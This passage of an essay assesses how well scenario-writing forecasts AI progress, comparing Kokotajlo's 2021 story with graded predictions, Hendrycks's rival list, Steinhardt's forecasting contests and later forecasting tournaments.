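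The two defences are compatible if the story has little effect on companies, which already knew most of what it describes, and a larger effect on people who didn't. Kokotajlo told Sun that many employees at AI companies already expected something more or less like *AI 2027*, which supports his view that the story wouldn't change their plans much. But nobody has measured its effect on either group, so his claim that the benefits are "incredibly worth it" and Huang's claim that the story makes the bad outcome more likely are both judgements.

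A community can also follow a story in a milder way, by planning for it without thinking it the most likely outcome. After *AI 2027* came out, the reader who wanted a third scenario suggested that people who leaned towards later dates, but took early ones seriously, might spend the next year or so on plans for an early arrival. If progress then seemed to have slowed, they could return to their longer plans. This could be sensible for any one of them, because there is less time to act if AI arrives early. He added that it might not suit someone whose main plan would barely fit into ten years, since losing a year could ruin it. If everyone in a field has read the same story, the field could lose many such plans at once.

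### Would more stories help?

Kokotajlo's answer to the charge of false certainty was more stories and branches. Anderson's experiment offers some support, since people who also explained the opposite outcome were less influenced by their first explanation. But the second story has to be believable. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman, who had people explain the results of sporting events, found in 1995 that any plausible alternative may be enough to make people think more broadly. Teams' past performance and experts' predictions gave a basis for judging what was plausible, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

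That makes the disappointing scenario contest more of a problem. An implausible entry probably won't make anyone less attached to *AI 2027*, and may make it look better by comparison. Kokotajlo also judged the entries' plausibility after spending months on his own detailed story, which, if Koehler is right, would have made other futures seem less plausible to him than they should. A panel that included people with very different timelines would be a better judge.

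New branches of *AI 2027* would do little to weaken a reader's belief in the parts that all the branches share. A reader who has anchored on 2027 needs to read a good story in which AI progress is much slower, and which describes what companies, customers and governments do in the meantime.

Even a large set of good stories would not solve the problem that Tetlock found. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 75 percent chance of staying together and a 25 percent chance of breaking up. After exploring several kinds of break-up, she gives 60 percent to Canada staying together and a total of 98 percent to the various break-ups, which adds up to 158 percent. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 percent, but lowers the chance of Canada staying together to 38 percent. Her probabilities are now consistent, but the exercise has roughly halved her original estimate without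 giving her any new evidence.

In a later Tetlock tournament, some forecasters were trained to think in scenarios. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, they learned about assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, and that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Another group learned probabilistic reasoning instead. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins calls it a rare exception to the lack of evidence that people can be trained to overcome their biases.

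A reader of AI scenarios could borrow this rule and add a step before it. Before reading any of the stories, she would divide 100 percent between a few broad outcomes, including "something else", and write the numbers down. After each story, she could raise the probability of one outcome only by lowering others by the same total, and she would note what she had learned that justified the change.

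## Does the record show that the method forecasts well?

Kokotajlo's 2021 story gave *AI 2027* much of its early credibility. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of the 2021 story, "He got it all right", then listed the exceptions. American chip controls and a strong Diplomacy program both arrived in late 2022, well before the story's dates, and the wave of AI propaganda it predicted hadn't come. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this record should make her trust his judgement in general, he said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

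One successful forecast is weaker evidence for the method if equally well-informed people would often succeed without it. Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident that writing year by year helps. She thinks an expert has a 40 percent chance of producing a forecast this good if the method helps, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. After seeing one success, she should be 67 percent confident that the method helps. But if the second figure is 35 percent, she should be only 53 percent confident. To estimate that figure, she needs to know how experts did with other methods.

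She also needs to know how many people tried. If twenty people each have a 10 percent chance of doing this well by luck, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them will, and that person's forecast is the one people will read about. This is less of a concern for Kokotajlo's story than for a forgotten post that someone found later, because LessWrong's moderators featured his story before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

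### The verdict on the 2021 story

Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". The hype of 2023 came as described, training runs cost over 100 million dollars, and revenue was high enough to cover them. Companies moved from simply making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and in 2026 AI assistants became useful. Other predictions were wrong. The chip shortage got worse in 2024 instead of easing, some companies did train bigger models that year, and the internet didn't split into separate political territories. Kokotajlo thought that events had followed the story more closely than he had expected and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

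A LessWrong user had already graded the story's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He found 35 claims that he could reasonably treat as predictions.

| Year in the story | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader's bottom row has an addition error in the last two columns, where it gives 8 and 6. The share of correct claims fell from 78 percent in 2022 to 44 percent in 2024. Forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future, so this decline doesn't count against the method.

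The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who by then was working with Kokotajlo. Other people could easily have scored some claims differently. The grader thought one of the story's most impressive predictions was that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger, while Collier listed it among the misses. The grader also first compared the forecast of 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest training run with a model that had used about a fourteenth as much. A commenter then pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used 3 × 10^25, which makes the forecast look far better.

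The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that people generally knew it already, a 2 that experts agreed on it, a 3 that it was speculative but on trend, and a 5 that no trend pointed to it. His averages imply a typical difficulty of about 2.4 for the claims that earned credit. So a good part of the story's score came from things that well-informed people already believed in 2021 or could have read off a trend. Predicting them was still an achievement, since most people weren't well informed, but it didn't require a special method.

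For comparison, he cited an earlier assessment of Isaac Asimov's predictions. Asimov averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness, and Kokotajlo averaged 1.43. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the gap is weak evidence about which of them had the better method.

### Where the errors fell

The LessWrong grader thought Kokotajlo's technical claims did better than his claims about society. This matters because the claims about society depended more on the method. To predict that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves, Kokotajlo mainly had to understand what researchers could already build. His prediction of a divided internet required him to reason through a chain of reactions, in which technology companies would use AI to moderate speech, conservatives would resent it and build their own services, and most people would end up living inside one online territory or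 another. If conditioning each year on the last improves forecasts, it should help most with chains like this one.

The story went wrong near the start. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and willing to influence debate through moderation, and he had expected this to continue. Instead, it went out of fashion, some of the companies came to support Donald Trump, and Musk bought Twitter. Conservatives then had much less need for their own internet. Each later step in the story might have been a sensible response to the one before, but he had extrapolated the first one from the politics of a particular moment.

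Political forecasts are hard by any method, so it helps to compare Kokotajlo's with other people's. Collier observed that in 2021 many people making bold predictions about AI, including some who were otherwise sceptical of it, expected it to have a large effect on misinformation and censorship. Kokotajlo made the same mistake in more detail. Repeatedly asking what would really happen next didn't keep him from making a common assumption.

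The size of the mistake is less certain. The separate internets clearly didn't appear, but Kokotajlo has "huge error bars" on how much AI propaganda is going undetected, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

He made a simpler error about chips, expecting companies to build factories faster than they did. The LessWrong grader counted seven new chip factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo rejected this as a general rule. He had predicted no boost to economic growth by 2026, and if anything he had underestimated how many people would be using chatbots. The error about chip factories comes from a single industry, so it doesn't settle the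 disagreement.

The story's assistants can also play video games with their users. This was a poor guess for a different reason. To follow most games, a model has to process a lot of visual information, which is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. Kokotajlo said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side. He could have done it in 2021, but the procedure didn't include a step for it.

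### The right destination by the wrong road

The Diplomacy passage is the best test of the story's reasoning, because developers in the story need the technique from their 2025 Diplomacy system to make their 2026 assistants. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that companies would combine language models with the trial-and-error training behind the strong game-playing programs of the 2010s, and that this would produce assistants that could use a computer for long stretches. But he told Collier that his account of how they would do it was "totally wrong". Companies trained their models on mathematics, programming and web research, and made little use of games.

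A program called Cicero did learn to play Diplomacy well, but in 2022, three years earlier than in the story. Kokotajlo recalled that it played as well as people only when they didn't know it was an AI, since otherwise they could have talked it into giving away its position. If Diplomacy had really been the step that made assistants possible, assistants should have come in about 2023. Instead, they came when they did in the story.

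Kokotajlo can fairly reply that Cicero wasn't the event he described, because it was built specifically for Diplomacy and its methods didn't carry over to other tasks. Even so, his date for assistants doesn't seem to have depended on the earlier steps in his story. He probably had a sense of how fast the field was moving and supplied a plausible route to where he thought it would be by 2026. The success is therefore better evidence that he judged the pace well than that he predicted the right chain of events.

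A company making plans could have relied on this story for when assistants would be useful. But if it had watched Diplomacy for an early sign, it would have been misled in 2022 and then missed the real progress in programming.

### What the author already knew

When Sun asked Kokotajlo in the jasmi.news interview why the story had been so accurate, he said he had followed the field for some time with forecasting in mind, knew the relevant trends, and understood the technology well enough to guess how people would react to it. He described his forecasts as putting into words the wisdom of the experts who had been paying attention, and barely mentioned the story's form.

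He believes dozens of people could have done as well. If so, the accuracy came from what he already knew, and the method helped him write it down. That may be valuable, since few of the others published anything, but it doesn't show that the method makes an expert more accurate. It would help to compare his forecast with what a similar expert predicted at the same time without writing a story.

Dan Hendrycks came close to providing this. He is a machine learning researcher who led the creation of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for testing AI. He was the reader who spent half an hour on a rival list of events and posted it under the story the next day. His list is mostly separate predictions, and he asked readers not to take any of them too seriously.

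Several of Hendrycks's predictions have held up very well. He expected models to start using browsers and other software in 2022 and to pass the main multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023. He also predicted that Musk would rejoin the effort to build safe advanced AI in 2023, the year Musk founded xAI. For 2025, he predicted that AI would be competitive with people on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of analyses on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI forecasters are now better than the general public and about level with active forecasters, but still behind the best human forecasters.

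His worst miss was on MATH, his own benchmark. He thought the best models would solve only about 40 percent of its problems in 2024, but they passed that mark in June 2022. He also predicted that in 2026 AI would become so good at hacking that it caused global instability. That prediction is hard to score because he didn't say how much instability he meant.

Hendrycks thus made several forecasts as striking as Kokotajlo's in half an hour, without writing a story. The comparison is imperfect because he had presumably just read Kokotajlo's story, which may have prompted some of his ideas, and his list is far shorter and leaves out most of the reasons. Still, the result fits Kokotajlo's own explanation that people who knew the field well could foresee much of this.

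### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Also in August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a contest for professional forecasters. Each forecaster gave probability distributions for the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. When the contest began, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 percent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3 percent, a level they hadn't expected until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they predicted about 57 percent and the result was about 68. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected in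 understanding video, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well AI recognises images altered to fool it.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score reached by June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Lifland had also published a prediction for 2022, and he agreed afterwards that it was quite poor. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 by how much progress the forecasters he hired expected, and he suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than them.

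The MATH result involved some bad luck, because the model that scored 50.3 percent came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the developers had released the model a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They would still have been badly wrong about what AI could do in the summer of 2022.

Kokotajlo never predicted a MATH score, so these results don't show that his story beat the professionals. He was also too cautious about the abilities that produced those scores. In his story for 2024, AI systems get distracted and produce gibberish when they write long notes to themselves. By June 2023, a model based on GPT-4 had reached 69.6 percent on MATH by writing out its solutions step by step, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). That result doesn't directly contradict his prediction, because solving a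 contest problem is easier than staying on track through a long task. But the LessWrong grader also thought that Kokotajlo had generally underestimated what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo, Hendrycks and the professionals all seem to have underestimated progress, and the professionals' error is the easiest to measure because they gave exact numbers.

### Later forecasts with numbers

Forecasters who gave probabilities soon did better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, and the crowd on Metaculus did about equally well. He then checked his reasons and found that he had named most of the causes of the improvement on MATH, such as larger models, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. The same kind of check exposed the problem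 with Diplomacy, and Steinhardt could make it without a story because he had written down why he expected each gain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament about large-scale risks, in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it most.

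Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions from 421 people, most of whom reported some experience in AI. Their median forecasts were mostly close to the results, but the one for a hacking benchmark was about 20 points too low. Ajeya Cotra, whose work Kokotajlo had used for his cost estimates in 2021, came third.

These forecasters were looking about a year ahead, which is much easier than looking five years ahead. Still, the results suggest that the professionals of 2021 lacked mainly familiarity with AI. Kokotajlo had it then, and many more people had it by 2025, whether or not they had ever written a scenario.

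### The stories nobody remembers

A fair test of the method would include everyone who used it. The natural comparison for Kokotajlo's story, which has been graded twice, is the other vignettes from the 2021 workshop. But many of those had no dates or were fiction about a single day, so they can't be graded the same way. That leaves only one well-known, dated, five-year story from the workshop, which isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

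The weak entries in the *AI 2027* scenario contest are a little more informative. Kokotajlo judged them before they could be checked against events, so his judgments show only what he found plausible. But if he was right about their quality, the method doesn't help a typical writer much, and his own success owes a good deal to his knowledge and skill.

Forecasts from 2024 are only partly settled. The six stories published from that year's scenario workshop have attracted far less attention than the 2021 post. The year's most famous forecast was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 that predicted human-level AI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a race with China. *How did Leo do* (2026) used the AI model Claude to check the essay's main claims against the evidence available in March 2026. One commenter thought Aschenbrenner's predictions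 had held up very well after nearly two years, except perhaps about China. The grading was done largely by an AI, so it needs independent checking. If it holds up, the essay will be another case of a well-informed insider forecasting well, though by making arguments rather than telling a story year by year.

Many other people made bold forecasts and were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post that collects dated claims, includes one person who expected a score of 75 percent on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The highest score listed in the post was 37.2 percent. Another person expected that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 and be able to consider a practically unlimited amount of text at once, but none did. So being excited about AI wasn't enough to forecast these years accurately. Kokotajlo told Collier that some insiders had been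 too optimistic, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though he thought they were far outnumbered by people who had dismissed human-level AI as science fiction.

### The challenge to critics

Kokotajlo challenges his critics to show a better story that they wrote in 2021. This is a reasonable reply to people with the benefit of hindsight, since it is much easier to say in 2026 that propaganda was a bad guess than it was to write a better story of the next five years in 2021. Apparently nobody has met the challenge. Hendrycks came closest, but his list is far less detailed.

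Someone who doubts the method may think that Kokotajlo had excellent judgement and would have been just as accurate with a list of trends and dates. She doesn't need a rival story to raise this doubt, just as a doctor doesn't need a rival drug to ask whether patients would have recovered without treatment. The lack of rival stories also weakens the claim that the method forecasts well, because there are no others to compare Kokotajlo's with.

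Experiments could supply the missing comparison. In the most relevant one so far, Tetlock's experts gave less accurate probabilities after working through scenarios about Canada and Japan. However, they were exploring many possible futures, whereas Kokotajlo was following one.

### Was progress smooth?

Whether Kokotajlo was right to write a story with few sudden breaks depends on what one measures. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The new pace was roughly 15 points a year, so the earlier pace must have been about 8. Someone who had extended the earlier trend from April 2024 to December 2025 would have ended up about 12 points too low, which is nine or ten months of progress at the new pace.

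In the story, 2024 is the quiet year, when models stop growing. Few readers of that chapter would have guessed that AI was about to improve faster than before. Kokotajlo wasn't simply wrong, though, because he didn't write that AI stopped improving, and the index measures test results, not model size.

In April 2024 the index began to climb more steeply. That is a milder surprise than a sudden jump, and an author who updates her story every year can adjust to it. The exact month may not be meaningful, because two straight lines fitted to gradually accelerating progress have to meet somewhere, even if nothing special happened at that point.

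Averaging many tests also hides jumps in single abilities. The top score on MATH rose from about 7 percent to 50 percent in one day. Three and a half years later, in January 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a smaller set of MATH problems, was 96.4 percent, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it. An author who needs only the general level of AI can do fairly well by assuming smooth progress, but one whose plot depends on when AI acquires a particular skill could be wrong by years.

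### How far the record reaches

Kokotajlo counts all the technological changes in his 2021 story, from text predictors to agents, as successes with roughly the right dates. He told Collier that *AI 2027* was easier to write in that it looked fewer years ahead, but probably harder overall. It includes more changes, such as large teams of AIs, systems that keep learning as they work, entirely new designs, and a huge increase in the speed of research.

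His record on the first group of changes is some evidence of how well he can forecast similar changes. It is much weaker evidence for the period after AI starts doing most of the research, because the 2021 story ends before that point.

The early part of *AI 2027* is a second trial by some of the same people, and its accuracy is also hard to measure. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected later dates than the scenario's authors, reviewed it after a year and found "an unnerving number of parallels" with real events. The reviewer added that a story is hard to evaluate because he couldn't count how many details were right or measure how close they came. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the authors, had first pushed their own dates back. In April 2026 they brought them forward by about a year and a half, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 4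 months instead of every 5.5.
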